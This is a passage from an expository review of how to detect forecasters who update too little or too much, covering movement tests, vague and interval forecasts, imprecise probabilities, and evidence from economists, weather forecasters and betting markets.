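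The test also works without outcomes, but less well. Over the two signals alone, the sluggish forecaster's movement is 0.039 and its uncertainty falls by 0.061, a shortfall of 0.0225. Including the outcome adds 0.055 to the shortfall. The first signal contributes nothing because the forecast starts at 50%, where 2pₜ − 1 is zero and so is the right-hand side of the identity. Without outcomes, the test therefore needs at least two updates to detect anything on a question that starts at 50%. Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone whose forecasts always went from 50% to 75% would pass the test on that update, despite an obvious violation of the martingale property that a plain average of the changes would easily catch.

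They also prove that underreaction, which they define as giving each signal too little weight, produces too little movement. This holds for a single signal if the forecaster starts from a correct forecast other than 50%, and for a series of signals if it starts from 50%. In a simulation with 20 signals, each correct 75% of the time, the forecaster raised each signal's effect on the odds to a power of 0.95, 0.85 or 0.75, and its movement was 95%, 84% or 73% of what it should have been. For a single signal, they note, the shortfall shrinks again when the forecaster treats the signal as almost pure noise, much as it does near the bottom of the table.

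A shortfall in movement can occur because a forecaster reacts too weakly to news, or because they give their existing belief too much weight and so grow more convinced of it whatever arrives. Augenblick and Rabin can separate the two cases by comparing a person's movement and uncertainty reduction with those of a perfect updater who saw the same signals. That comparison requires the perfect updater's forecasts, and an evaluator who had those would have little need for a consistency check.

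### How many questions does it take?

A single stream can show that a forecaster moves too much. If a question starts at 50%, a consistent forecaster's expected movement is 0.25. Movement can't be negative, so it can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin lower the threshold from 5 to 2.69, and a stream that exceeds it is strong evidence of a mistake.

No similar limit exists for too little movement. In one example, a politician will win an election unless they make a gaffe, which has a small chance of happening each day, and their overall chance of winning is 50%. As the days pass without a gaffe, a perfect forecaster's probability of a win rises gradually from 50% to 100%. With 100 days to go, the movement adds up to only about 0.003, almost a hundred times less than the average of 0.25. Half of all such races have no gaffe, and the other half contain a sudden fall large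 enough to bring the average up to 0.25. An evaluator who sees only one smooth rise can't tell a sluggish forecaster from a perfect one who is allowing for a possible gaffe.

With many streams, an evaluator can set a lower limit on total movement, but the limit is loose if the evaluator assumes nothing about the news. For 200 independent questions that start at 50%, total movement should average 50, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that it lies between 14.6 and 85.4 with at least 95% probability. The sluggish forecaster with α = 0.5 would average about 35, well inside those limits. By the same formula, its expected total falls below the lower limit only once there are a little over 1,000 questions.

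Their main test uses a normal approximation instead and is much more sensitive. In the two-signal example, the sluggish forecaster's expected shortfall reaches twice its standard error after about 14 questions. Because the approximation fails for collections of tiny movements, such as a smooth climb towards an election, they advise using the test only when total movement is at least 3. The sluggish forecaster reaches that total after about 18 questions.

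Milder errors take more streams to detect. One simulated forecaster raised each signal's effect on the odds to the power 0.85, when the signals were right 75% of the time. The movement test rejected this forecaster in 13% of trials with 10 streams, 25% with 30 and 63% with 100. With 100 streams, a test for correlation between successive changes, which economists commonly apply to official forecasts, rejected the forecaster in only 14% of trials, and a test of the average change did so in 8%. All of these tests reject a perfect updater about 5% of the time, so the last two did little better than chance.

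### Noise and rounding

With exact records, a forecaster who barely moves is easier to catch than one who updates almost fully. Consider the two forecasters with a drift of 0.014, and suppose the evaluator knows the first signal on each question and looks for an average second move of twice its standard error. For α = 0.95, this takes about 750 questions, because the large, proper responses to news obscure the small error. For α = 0.05, it takes only a handful, because the forecasts hardly vary apart from a small drift in the predicted direction.

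Exact records are rare, however, because people round their forecasts and a language model may give slightly different answers to the same prompt. If each report contains a random error of about five percentage points, catching the α = 0.05 forecaster takes about 100 questions. Rounding can hide the drift completely. A forecaster with α = 0.03 who rounds to the nearest 5% reports 50% at every step of the two-signal example, just as a constant forecaster would.

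Random error also biases the movement test. Each report that is too high or too low creates a move away from the true forecast and another move back. Augenblick and Rabin show that errors with variance σ² add 2σ² of apparent excess movement per step. This can cancel the shortfall that sluggishness causes. In the two-signal example without outcomes, errors with a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points are enough for the sluggish forecaster to pass the test. With the outcome included, the errors need a standard deviation of about 11 points.

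Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, propose a correction for noise in measured beliefs. They used a second language model to estimate beliefs from written reasoning, and those estimates are noisy. An error in one report shifts the changes just before and after it in opposite directions, so they estimate the noise from this pattern and subtract it. They tested the method on a simulated perfect updater with noise added to its reports. Before the correction, the updater seemed to overreact by 0.024 per step, close to the 0.025 that the formula predicts. After the correction, the figure was −0.001, indistinguishable from zero.

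This correction protects a good forecaster from a false charge of overreaction, but it doesn't reliably expose a sluggish one. It assumes that true changes in belief don't follow one another in a predictable direction, but a sluggish forecaster's changes tend to repeat in the same direction, which hides the bouncing that noise causes. In the two-signal example with errors of 7.5 points, the noise estimate is negative on average, the method replaces negative estimates with zero, and the sluggish forecaster still passes. An evaluator could avoid the problem by asking for each forecast several times and measuring the noise directly.

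### Forecasters, a baseball algorithm and a betting market

When Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to real forecasts, they found that the forecasts moved too much. Between 2011 and 2014, 3,408 volunteers made 593,218 forecasts of 291 geopolitical events and could update them whenever they liked. Movement was 20% greater than the reduction in uncertainty when the outcomes were added to the forecast streams, and 32% greater when they were not.

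Noise probably doesn't explain the excess movement. The random error in a forecast near 50% would need a standard deviation of 13 percentage points to produce a 20% excess in otherwise perfect forecasters. The excess was also a stable trait. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. Augenblick and Rabin add that if people's real opinions fluctuate at random, it may be right to count the fluctuation as a failure of reasoning instead of correcting for it.

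Some individuals may still be sluggish despite the average, since 36% of the forecasters didn't have excess movement. One person can also respond too weakly to important news and change their predictions for no reason between news items, and the test would measure only the net effect. The volunteers were paid for taking part, not for accuracy, so they may have been less careful than professionals.

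Expectations about pay show a much larger excess. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) applied the test to 2,459 people in a national US survey who described the range of wage offers they expected twice, four months apart. For a quantity such as a wage, uncertainty is measured by the variance of the person's beliefs instead of p(1 − p). Movement was 518% of the reduction in uncertainty, and their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the excess. They caution that a coherent person who starts with wrong beliefs about wages can also fail the test.

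The one case of too little movement was an algorithm from the baseball website Fangraphs. It estimates each team's chance of winning after every play from the results of past games that reached a similar position. Across 11,753 games from 2006 to 2010, the movement in its forecasts was 93% of the reduction in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin call it "too tame" and suggest that baseball may have changed since the seasons the algorithm draws on. If teams with a certain lead used to win 90% of the time and now always win, the algorithm will still give them a 90% chance, and its forecasts will tend to rise from there. That would make it a coherent forecaster with an outdated model, much like the one who thought the signals were right two times in three.

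Prices on Betfair, a British betting exchange, came closest to the ideal. Over 286,257 sporting events, movement exceeded uncertainty reduction by 4.6%, and by only 1.2% after Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades, which seem to add noise to the price. They report that prices clearly overreacted early in the events and clearly underreacted later, so the near-balance came partly from two errors that happened to offset each other.

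## How do vague forecasts avoid being caught?

An evaluator can't run the temporal and logical checks on a forecaster who gives no numbers. A forecaster who does give numbers can still commit to almost nothing by choosing a very wide range or a question that never gets a clear answer.

### Words in place of numbers

In March 1951, the CIA's Office of National Estimates warned policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had about 65% in mind, much higher than the official had assumed. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

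A phrase as loose as "serious possibility" passes a consistency check because some consistent set of probabilities will always fit it. If the office had used the same words again after a month of alarming news, it could have said that it meant 20% the first time and 80% the second, or 50% both times. The phrase also passes the Negation check, since an attack and no attack can both be serious possibilities.

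The vagueness that protects forecasters can mislead their readers. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". He took this to mean that the odds were good.

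Kent's remedy was a table of five phrases with fixed meanings. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. The other three were "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%). Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought the table gave language a false precision, and he never got the office to adopt it. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a survey that found general agreement about what "probable" and its equivalents meant, but much disagreement about other expressions.

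Fixed meanings let an evaluator run the temporal check, but a good forecaster may then fail it. In the two-signal example, a correct forecaster at 0.8 after one yes signal says "probable", and the evaluator records 0.75. The next report will be "almost certain" with probability 0.68 and "chances about even" with probability 0.32, for an average of

0.68 × 0.93 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.792.

The evaluator therefore sees a drift of 0.042, even though the forecasts behind the words are perfect. This is three times the drift of the slightly sluggish forecaster with α = 0.95. A forecaster who says "possible" at every step shows no drift.

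### The cost of rounding

Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasters lose by using broad categories. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and recalculated the Brier scores. Two bins correspond to saying only that something is likely or unlikely, and three to low, medium and high confidence. Seven bins match the number of categories in official US intelligence guidelines, although the categories in the 2015 version have unequal widths. The table shows the average increase in the Brier score per question, with the median in brackets.

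| Forecasters | Two bins | Three bins | Seven equal bins | Seven bins, 2015 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31% (22%) | 12% (7%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.7% (0.9%) |
| Untrained individuals | 15% (10%) | 6% (4%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.6%) |
| Trained groups | 49% (30%) | 18% (11%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 0.8% (0.9%) |
| Superforecasters | 562% (142%) | 236% (55%) | 40% (10%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

Rounding worsens the best forecasters' scores most. The percentage increases for superforecasters are large partly because their scores were so low to begin with. A forecast of 98% for an event that happens scores 0.0004, and moving it to 75% raises the score to 0.0625, 156 times as much. Most of the superforecasters' loss came from such extreme forecasts. With seven equal bins, rounding raised their scores by 86% on average in the two outermost bins but by 1.8% in the middle one.

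The two-signal example shows a similar pattern. Rounding to seven equal bins barely changes the correct forecaster's final score of 0.118, and rounding to three raises it to 0.126. With two bins it rises to 0.163, slightly worse than the 0.16 of someone who saw only one signal and reported an exact number. Saying only "likely" or "unlikely" therefore loses all the accuracy gained from the second signal.

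Rounding helped only with probabilities near 0% or 100%. For forecasters as a whole, moving these to the middle of the outermost bin improved the median score by 0.5%, presumably because some of the forecasts were overconfident. The study doesn't show how much precision improves forecasts on questions that take years to resolve, since the average forecast concerned an event only 76 days away.

However, the study probably understates how much accuracy is lost when forecasts are put into words. It assumes that every reader takes a phrase to mean the exact middle of its bin. Kent's colleagues didn't do this even with a phrase they had approved themselves. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* studied people who read reports that expressed forecasts in words. On average, reading the reports did not make them more accurate. When readers moved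 their probabilities in the opposite direction to the one a report implied, they tended to be right to do so. The reports may have been wrong, so this result can't be attributed to vague language alone.

### Very wide intervals

A forecaster may give an 80% interval for a quantity such as next year's inflation rate, which is a range that should contain the answer with 80% probability. A natural consistency check is whether the forecaster's later estimates fall inside the original interval. Wider intervals are more likely to pass this check, and an interval from minus infinity to infinity can't fail it.

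An evaluator can't catch vague forecasts by objecting when too many later estimates fall inside the forecast interval, because the right share depends on how much news arrives. Suppose the quantity follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correct 80% interval is then −1.28 to 1.28. If no news arrives, the forecaster's best estimate stays at 0, which is always inside the interval, so a perfect record may only reflect a lack of news. If news removes half of the variance, the new estimate falls inside 93% of the time. If news reveals the answer, the final estimate is the answer itself, which falls inside 80% of the time.

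Known outcomes allow a better test. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) defines the coverage rate as the share of intervals that contain the true value, and recommends the narrowest intervals that have the right coverage. An 80% interval of ±5 fails on coverage because it contains the true value almost every time. But a forecaster can fake the right coverage rate by giving ±5 on eight questions out of ten and an absurd range that misses the true value on the other two.

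The interval score prevents this by charging for width and for misses together. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how it works. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α,

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval),

where the distance is zero if y lies inside. (This α is the intended miss rate, not the sluggish forecaster's fraction.) Lower is better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each unit by which the outcome misses the interval costs 10. The table gives the expected scores for the standard normal quantity.

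| Interval | Share of outcomes inside | Width | Expected penalty for misses | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | 0% | 0 | 7.98 | 7.98 |
| ±0.5 | 38% | 1 | 3.96 | 4.96 |
| ±1.28 | 80% | 2.56 | 0.95 | 3.51 |
| ±2 | 95% | 4 | 0.17 | 4.17 |
| ±5 | Almost 100% | 10 | Almost 0 | 10.00 |

The correct interval does best because the score is proper. Moving both ends outwards by a tiny distance d adds 2d to the width, but takes 10d off the score whenever the outcome would have missed. These effects balance when 20% of outcomes miss, which is the intended miss rate for an 80% interval. The ±5 interval scores even worse than the single number 0. The forecaster who fakes coverage does worse still, with an average score of 28 if the absurd range on two questions in ten is the single number 10.

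Better-informed forecasters also expect better scores. A forecaster whose information removes half of the variance can give a narrower 80% interval and expects to score about 2.48. Someone without that information who honestly gives ±1.28 expects a score about one point worse, while someone who exaggerates their uncertainty to ±5 expects one about 7.5 points worse.

Forecasters also give intervals for probabilities, such as "a 10–20% chance of rain". Mitchell and Ferro prove in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts* that applying the Brier score to the middle of the range is proper only if all the permitted ranges have the same width. For example, suppose the permitted ranges include "0–20%" and "20–80%", and a forecaster believes the probability is 25%. This is closer to 10%, the middle of the first range, than to 50%, the middle of the second, so the forecaster would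 expect a better score from the first range even though it doesn't contain 25%. Mitchell and Ferro derive scores that work for unequal ranges, but they assume that the forecaster has an exact probability in mind and reports it coarsely.

### Questions that no outcome can settle

A forecaster can give an exact probability and still avoid commitment if the question is loose. Kent's example of a typical intelligence briefing includes the judgement that a country will probably extend an airfield "sooner or later". Because this judgement has no deadline, it can come true but can never turn out false. A forecaster who says 80% every year passes the temporal check, and an evaluator can't use the anchored version of the check because the stream of forecasts has no end.

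Forecasters can also avoid being caught by adding conditions. Kent admits that when analysts had to estimate something they couldn't, they sometimes wrote that it would probably continue, but only if several other things happened, and gave no estimate of whether those things would happen. The ExpEvidence and Cond checks both need the probability of the condition, so an evaluator can't run either.

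Ambiguous wording does the most damage when the forecaster helps decide afterwards what it meant. Suppose someone says 80% on all 1,000 questions in the two-signal example, without looking at either signal. Half of the questions end in yes, so the forecaster is badly calibrated and scores 0.34. But if the wording is loose, the forecaster may be able to exclude 375 of the 500 failures by saying "that wasn't the kind of attack I meant". Exactly 80% of the remaining 625 questions ended in yes, so the forecaster now looks perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16, the same as someone who read one signal and used it correctly.

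The remedy is for someone other than the forecaster to set each question's wording and the rule for settling it in advance, and to count every question that gets dropped. The tournament that Friedman and colleagues studied met the first requirement by using questions precise enough for judges to settle clearly. They describe this precision as the main difference between the tournament's questions and those that real analysts face.

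### Sets of probabilities

Some philosophers think a vague forecast can be the correct one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the example of whether the world will warm by more than four degrees by 2080. A forecaster to whom 0.75 seems about right may have no reason to prefer it to 0.75001. On this view, a forecaster with weak evidence should hold a set of probabilities, such as everything from 0.6 to 0.8, and update each by Bayes' rule.

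Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* presents the argument with two urns. The first contains 50 black and 50 white marbles. The second contains 100 marbles, each black or white, in unknown proportions. A forecaster who gives a 0.5 chance of drawing black from each urn seems to claim knowledge about the second that they don't have. The philosopher Jim Joyce concludes that the forecast for the second urn should be a range, because any single number would go beyond the evidence.

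This is a serious argument, but the weaker evidence about the second urn still shows in how far an exact forecast moves when more evidence arrives. Suppose someone draws a marble ten times from each urn, putting it back each time, and it is always black. The forecast for the first urn should stay at 0.5. If the forecaster began by treating every mixture as equally likely, the forecast for the second should rise to about 0.92.

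The widest sets may not move at all. In the two-signal example, suppose a forecaster knows how reliable the signals are but allows any starting probability strictly between 0 and 1. Two yes signals multiply the odds by 16, but some starting probabilities are so close to 0 that they remain close to 0, and the range is still 0 to 1. The same is true after any finite number of signals, which is called belief inertia. The forecaster passes the temporal check because each probability in the set follows Bayes' rule and the range never changes, so every later forecast falls inside today's range. A narrower starting range of 0.1 to 0.9 moves to between 0.64 and 0.993 after two yes signals.

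Narrowing the range isn't always enough. Vallinder considers a coin of unknown bias that lands heads 500 times in 1,000 flips, which strongly suggests a fair coin. One common kind of starting belief works as though the forecaster had already seen a heads and b tails. After h heads in n flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is

(a + h)/(a + b + n).

With a = 9,400 and b = 600, the forecast starts at 0.94 and is still at 0.9 after the 1,000 flips. If the set contains beliefs of every degree of stubbornness, then for any given probability, some will end up there. Vallinder proves that even a forecaster who limits the starting range to, say, 0.2 to 0.8 will never get a narrower one. The set as a whole never approaches the truth, even though any single belief in it eventually would.

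A forecaster can escape inertia by limiting stubbornness. If a and b must add up to 2, the starting range is still 0 to 1, but after 500 heads in 1,000 flips it shrinks to between 0.499 and 0.501. However, nothing in the evidence picks out the number 2, which is a problem for Joyce. He accepts inertia in the coin case because he thinks someone who knows nothing about a coin also doesn't know what they should learn from its flips. Vallinder replies that the same reasoning, applied to beliefs held before any evidence, would make learning impossible on almost every subject. *Evidentialism, inertia, and imprecise probability* defends a different method of updating, developed by the philosopher Henry Kyburg, that avoids inertia in a broad range of cases.

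Scoring these forecasts against outcomes is also difficult. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no score for imprecise probabilities is strictly proper, meaning that none makes honesty the only best policy, as Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler explain in *Scoring imprecise credences*.

Suppose an evaluator using the Brier score, where lower is better, gives the report "between 0 and 1" a fixed score regardless of the outcome. If that score is 0.3, nobody should make the report, because saying 0.5 guarantees 0.25. If it is 0.2, anyone with an exact belief between about 0.28 and 0.72 expects a better score from claiming to know nothing. Someone who believes 0.6, for example, expects to score 0.24 by saying so. If it is 0.25, reporting total ignorance earns the same score as reporting a confident belief that the chances are even. Letting the score depend on the outcome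 doesn't help, because any pair of scores either is no better than some exact forecast's or tempts someone with an exact belief to lie.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, avoid the theorem's conclusion by including the person who will use the forecast. That person needs a method for turning a range into a decision, such as averaging it or preparing for the worst case. If the score depends on a method drawn at random, and the forecaster knows only how likely each method is to be drawn, the forecaster does best by reporting their true range. The evaluator then scores the forecast for a particular use, and the forecaster can no longer avoid the consequences of being vague.

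Where no such user exists, an evaluator can still ask for a number without asking anyone to believe it. A forecaster who thinks the evidence supports no particular probability can report 0.5 as a choice rather than a belief. One who prefers to give a range should have to say in advance how particular evidence would narrow it. The forecaster who limits a and b can do this for the coin, but one whose range will be 0 to 1 after any number of flips can't. An evaluator should treat that second forecast as a constant 0.5.

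## Do human experts and official forecasts update too little?

Economic forecasts usually update too little when researchers average them across forecasters, but the evidence about individual forecasters is mixed. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) introduced the standard test. A forecast is weakly efficient if it makes full use of the forecaster's own earlier forecasts, in which case the last revision doesn't help predict the next one. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of them. This means that a forecaster who had just raised a forecast tended to raise it again.

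This is a temporal check of the kind Augenblick and Rabin describe, with the last revision as f. For the sluggish forecaster, who closes a fraction α of the gap to the correct forecast, the expected next revision is 1 − α times the last one.

Later studies found a less uniform pattern. *Analyzing Fixed-event Forecast Revisions* (Franses, Chang and McAleer, 2011) collected estimates of the slope that relates each revision to the one before. An efficient forecaster has a slope of zero.

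| Forecasts | Average slope |
|---|---|
| UK National Institute of Economic and Social Research, GDP | −0.41 |
| The same institute, inflation | −0.23 |
| US Department of Agriculture, corn harvest | 0.40 |
| The same department, soybean harvest | 0.21 |
| Consensus Economics survey, pooled forecasts, GDP in 12 countries | 0.31 |
| The same, inflation | 0.16 |
| Consensus Economics survey, individual forecasters, GDP in the G7 | 0.09 |
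| The same, inflation | −0.04 |

The last four rows come from surveys by the same company. The pooled forecasts drift, but the individual forecasts hardly do. If the sluggish forecaster were a good model of the pooled GDP forecasts, a slope of 0.31 would mean they close 69% of the gap each time.

Franses and colleagues warn that the slope's sign is hard to interpret. They treat a forecast as a statistical model's prediction plus the forecaster's intuition. If a forecaster uses only intuition, and that intuition is independent random noise each month, the slope is −0.5 because random rises tend to reverse. A positive slope suggests that the forecaster underreacts to news at first and catches up later. A slope of zero may come from a forecaster who follows a good model, or from one who has no model and whose intuition follows a random walk. They also suspect that researchers have rejected efficiency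 too often because many used biased standard errors.

### From revisions to errors

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, examine whether revisions predict the errors that remain. Their regression has the form

outcome − forecast = c + b × (latest revision) + noise.

Suppose the correct forecast is a distance g from the old one. The sluggish forecaster revises by αg and leaves a gap of (1 − α)g, so the remaining error is on average (1 − α)/α times the revision. This ratio is the coefficient b, which equals 1 when α = 0.5. In the two-signal example, a forecaster with this α moves by 0.15 after a yes signal and is still 0.15 away from the correct forecast.

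Unlike Nordhaus's regression, this one requires outcomes, but both can distinguish between forecasters that have the same drift. The forecaster with α = 0.05 has b = 19 and a slope of 0.95 in Nordhaus's regression, while the forecaster with α = 0.95 has b = 0.05 and a slope of 0.05. A constant forecaster makes no revisions, so an evaluator can't run either regression on it.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko found pervasive evidence of sluggishness, which they call information rigidity, in US and international data from professional forecasters and others. For comparison, the pooled GDP slope of 0.31 in the table corresponds to a b of about 0.45.

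### Sluggish averages of alert forecasters

*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to individual forecasts as well as averages. Individual forecasters typically overreacted to news, while the average forecast underreacted.

A group's average forecast can be sluggish even when its members are not. One reason is that they may not all read the news at the same time. Suppose half of a group sees the first signal this week and the other half next week. Each person moves from 0.5 to 0.8 after a yes, but the group's average spends a week at 0.65. This is probably not the whole explanation. The World Economic Forum's *Why economic forecasts are slow to change* (2014) describes two decades of forecasts for 36 countries, in which the averages were sluggish even though individuals revised quite often.

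Averages can also be sluggish if everyone reads the news at once but sees it imperfectly. Take a large group of the badly connected forecasters described earlier, who receive the real signal half of the time and a random one otherwise. Each correctly reports 0.65 after receiving a yes and 0.35 after a no. If the real signal is yes, three quarters of the group receive a yes, and the average forecast is

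0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.575.

But the real signal justifies a forecast of 0.8. The average has moved by 0.075 and is still 0.225 too low, so b is 3 for the group. For each member b is zero, because 65% of the questions on which they say 0.65 resolve yes. Each member is right to distrust their own signal, but the random errors largely cancel in the average, so the average should move further than any member does.

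If every member instead overreacts and says 0.7 or 0.3, an individual who moves up by 0.2 ends up 0.05 too high on average, which gives a b of −0.25. But the group average rises only to 0.6, so its b is still 2. This is the pattern that Bordalo and colleagues found. Drift in an average therefore doesn't show what, if anything, its contributors did wrong.

Economists still disagree about whether individual forecasters underreact or overreact. In a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Fuhrer found significant underreaction in individual answers to two surveys of professional forecasters and one of consumers. Random reporting errors may account for some of the apparent overreaction in other studies. If someone accidentally enters a number that is too high, it appears in the regression as an upward revision and a forecast that was too high, which is the same pattern overreaction produces.

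### Forecasts that wait for months

Forecasters may also change their minds without updating their reported forecasts. In *Lumpy Forecasts*, Baley and Turén (2024) followed about 100 professional forecasters a year who predicted annual US inflation for the financial data company Bloomberg from 2010 to 2019. The forecasters changed their forecasts in only 43% of months, and when they did, the average change was about a quarter of a percentage point. They revised less often as the end of the year approached, although a new official inflation figure came out every month. They were also less likely to change a forecast the longer it had stood.

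These forecasters were clearly slow to report news, yet they nearly passed Nordhaus's test. The correlation between one month's revision and the next was −0.04, or −0.11 excluding months without a change. Someone who waits and then updates fully doesn't make repeated revisions in the same direction, as a sluggish forecaster does. In the two-signal example, a person who says 0.5 after the first signal and gives the correct forecast after the second has a first revision of zero, which can't predict the second revision. Baley and Turén also removed anyone who made no revisions during the year, so the sample contains no constant forecasters.

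They can reproduce the pattern by modelling forecasters who reason correctly but face a fixed penalty for each revision and prefer to stay near the average forecast. They interpret the penalty as a preference for stable forecasts, but it could just as well be the effort of updating a model and logging in. Consulting firms revised 1.4 times as often as universities and research centres. This fits either interpretation, since consultants may have more reason to keep their published forecasts current.

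### Does a reputation for consistency cause sluggishness?

Forecasters may deliberately update too little if changing their minds makes them look bad. Falk and Zimmermann (2017), in *Consistency as a Signal of Skills*, tested this in a simple experiment in which one person judged another. Consistent people were more skilled, the judges valued consistency, and people responded by acting consistently.

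It is reasonable to infer skill from consistency because someone who knows more at the start has less to learn later. Suppose an able forecaster has seen the first signal before giving a first forecast, while a less able one has seen nothing. Both see everything before their second forecast. The average squared revision is then 0.042 for the able forecaster and 0.132 for the other. A client who sees only a forecaster's two forecasts should suspect that one who makes a large revision is less able, so a less able forecaster can look better by revising too little.

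Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996), in *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, built testable models of this argument, in which a rational forecaster compromises between being accurate and imitating able forecasters. If the models were right, forecasts would be biased towards patterns typical of able forecasters. In the data, forecasts were instead biased towards patterns typical of forecasters with large errors. Ehrbeck and Waldmann concluded that the evidence contradicted their models and fitted psychological explanations better.

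Others have since found evidence of this behaviour, known as "rational stubbornness". *Rational Bias In Yield Curve Forecasts* (Peterson, 2001) studied forecasts of bond yields from 1987 to 1996 and found that forecasters gave too much weight to their own previous forecasts, apparently to resemble more able colleagues. Revising too little was correlated with larger errors, but this doesn't show why forecasters did it, because it makes forecasts less accurate whether they are protecting their reputations or are just slow to learn.

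A better test is whether forecasters are most stubborn when stubbornness would benefit them most. *Can rational stubbornness explain forecast biases?* (Deschamps and Ioannidis, 2013) tests this on forecasts of GDP in the G7 countries from 1989 to 2010. Forecasters underreacted more when large revisions were a strong sign of low ability, and were less likely to underreact when the size of revisions was unrelated to ability. It is not obvious why a purely psychological bias would follow that pattern. The evidence is thinner for official or semi-official bodies. *Are forecasters reluctant to revise their predictions?* examines 35 years of joint predictions by German economic research institutes and finds "some evidence" of bias towards the old forecast.

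However, the theory doesn't always favour consistency. *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change* (Li, 2007) models a consultant who reports twice on whether a project will be profitable. If a capable consultant's information improves faster than a mediocre one's, the capable consultant trusts the new information when it conflicts with the old and changes their mind. The mediocre one is more tempted to repeat the first report and gamble on being right both times. When pay rises steeply enough with perceived ability, a change of mind becomes a sign of ability. But if the mediocre consultant's information improves faster, both kinds stick to their first report, so the second report is worthless to the client.

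Stubbornness may also be self-limiting. In the model of *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025), repeating a forecast impresses the market less when the market expects many low-ability experts to repeat theirs. On the other hand, *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) describes a model in which making any prediction initially lowers an analyst's reputation, while staying silent slowly improves it.

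Li shows that a client can remove the incentive to appear consistent by asking for a single report at the end. An evaluator running a temporal check can't do this, because the check needs the earlier forecasts too. Forecasters who know that someone will compare their forecasts over time have a new reason to keep them close together.

### Hurricane tracks and tomorrow's temperature

Weather forecasters face the same problem in public. A hurricane's predicted path may swing east with one set of computer simulations and west with the next, which meteorologists call the "windshield wiper effect". Forecasters can try to avoid this by moving the published track only part of the way towards the latest simulations.

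A forecaster who moves only partway toward new evidence isn't necessarily sluggish. If one set of simulations moves a storm's expected landfall 100 km east, and on average half of such a move is later reversed, the correct shift is 50 km, and later revisions will average zero. A forecaster who shifts the track by only 20 km to avoid alarming people will, on average, have to move it another 30 km east. Applying Nordhaus's test to many storms can distinguish the two forecasters.

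*Avoiding the Windshield Wiper Effect* surveyed 254 working meteorologists about how they handle uncertainty in hurricane tracks and explain it to the public. Its main findings are about the graphics forecasters use and their role in spreading information. The survey is evidence that the profession takes the problem seriously, but not that official tracks move too little.

Shifts in a hurricane's forecast track may bother the public less than forecasters fear. Sherman-Morris and Del Valle-Martinez (2017), in *Optimistic bias and the consistency of hurricane track forecasts*, showed people at two coastal universities a series of forecast maps. In some series the track stayed steady, and in others it veered away for a time. Most measures of perceived danger didn't depend on which series people saw. But forecasters may worry more about whether people will believe the next warning, which judgements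 of danger don't directly measure.

Daily temperature forecasts provide much more data. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) compared prices on the betting exchange Kalshi with the National Blend of Models, the US National Weather Service's statistical combination of several weather models. Across 7,590 days of data from seven American cities, the market's typical error was about 10% smaller than the blend's. Market prices also predicted how the blend would be revised. For each degree Fahrenheit that the market's forecast was above the blend, the next update raised the blend by 0.04 degrees on average. By its final update, the blend had closed 15% of the gap.

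So anyone watching the market could predict which way the official number would move. This violates the martingale property if the information Iₜ includes market prices. But the blend may lack information that traders have, like the forecaster who reads only one of the two signals, so the result doesn't show that it responds too slowly to the information it does have. The blend is also a statistical product, so human caution can't explain the result. Crosier compares the errors of the Weather Service's human-edited forecast with those of the blend, and finds the human-edited forecast slightly worse, but doesn't test its revisions.

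### Accurate forecasters take small steps

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed over 400,000 predictions from a four-year geopolitical tournament and found that the accurate forecasters tended to update in small, frequent steps. Small revisions alone are therefore not evidence of sluggishness. The paper also reports that people who were inclined to change their forecasts, rather than confirm them, improved more over time.

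The researchers explain in Scientific American that they randomly assigned about half of the participants to a one-hour forecasting course. Those who took it made smaller, more frequent updates than the others and were more accurate. The random assignment shows that the course improved accuracy, but the smaller updates may not be the reason, because the course may have changed update size and accuracy separately.

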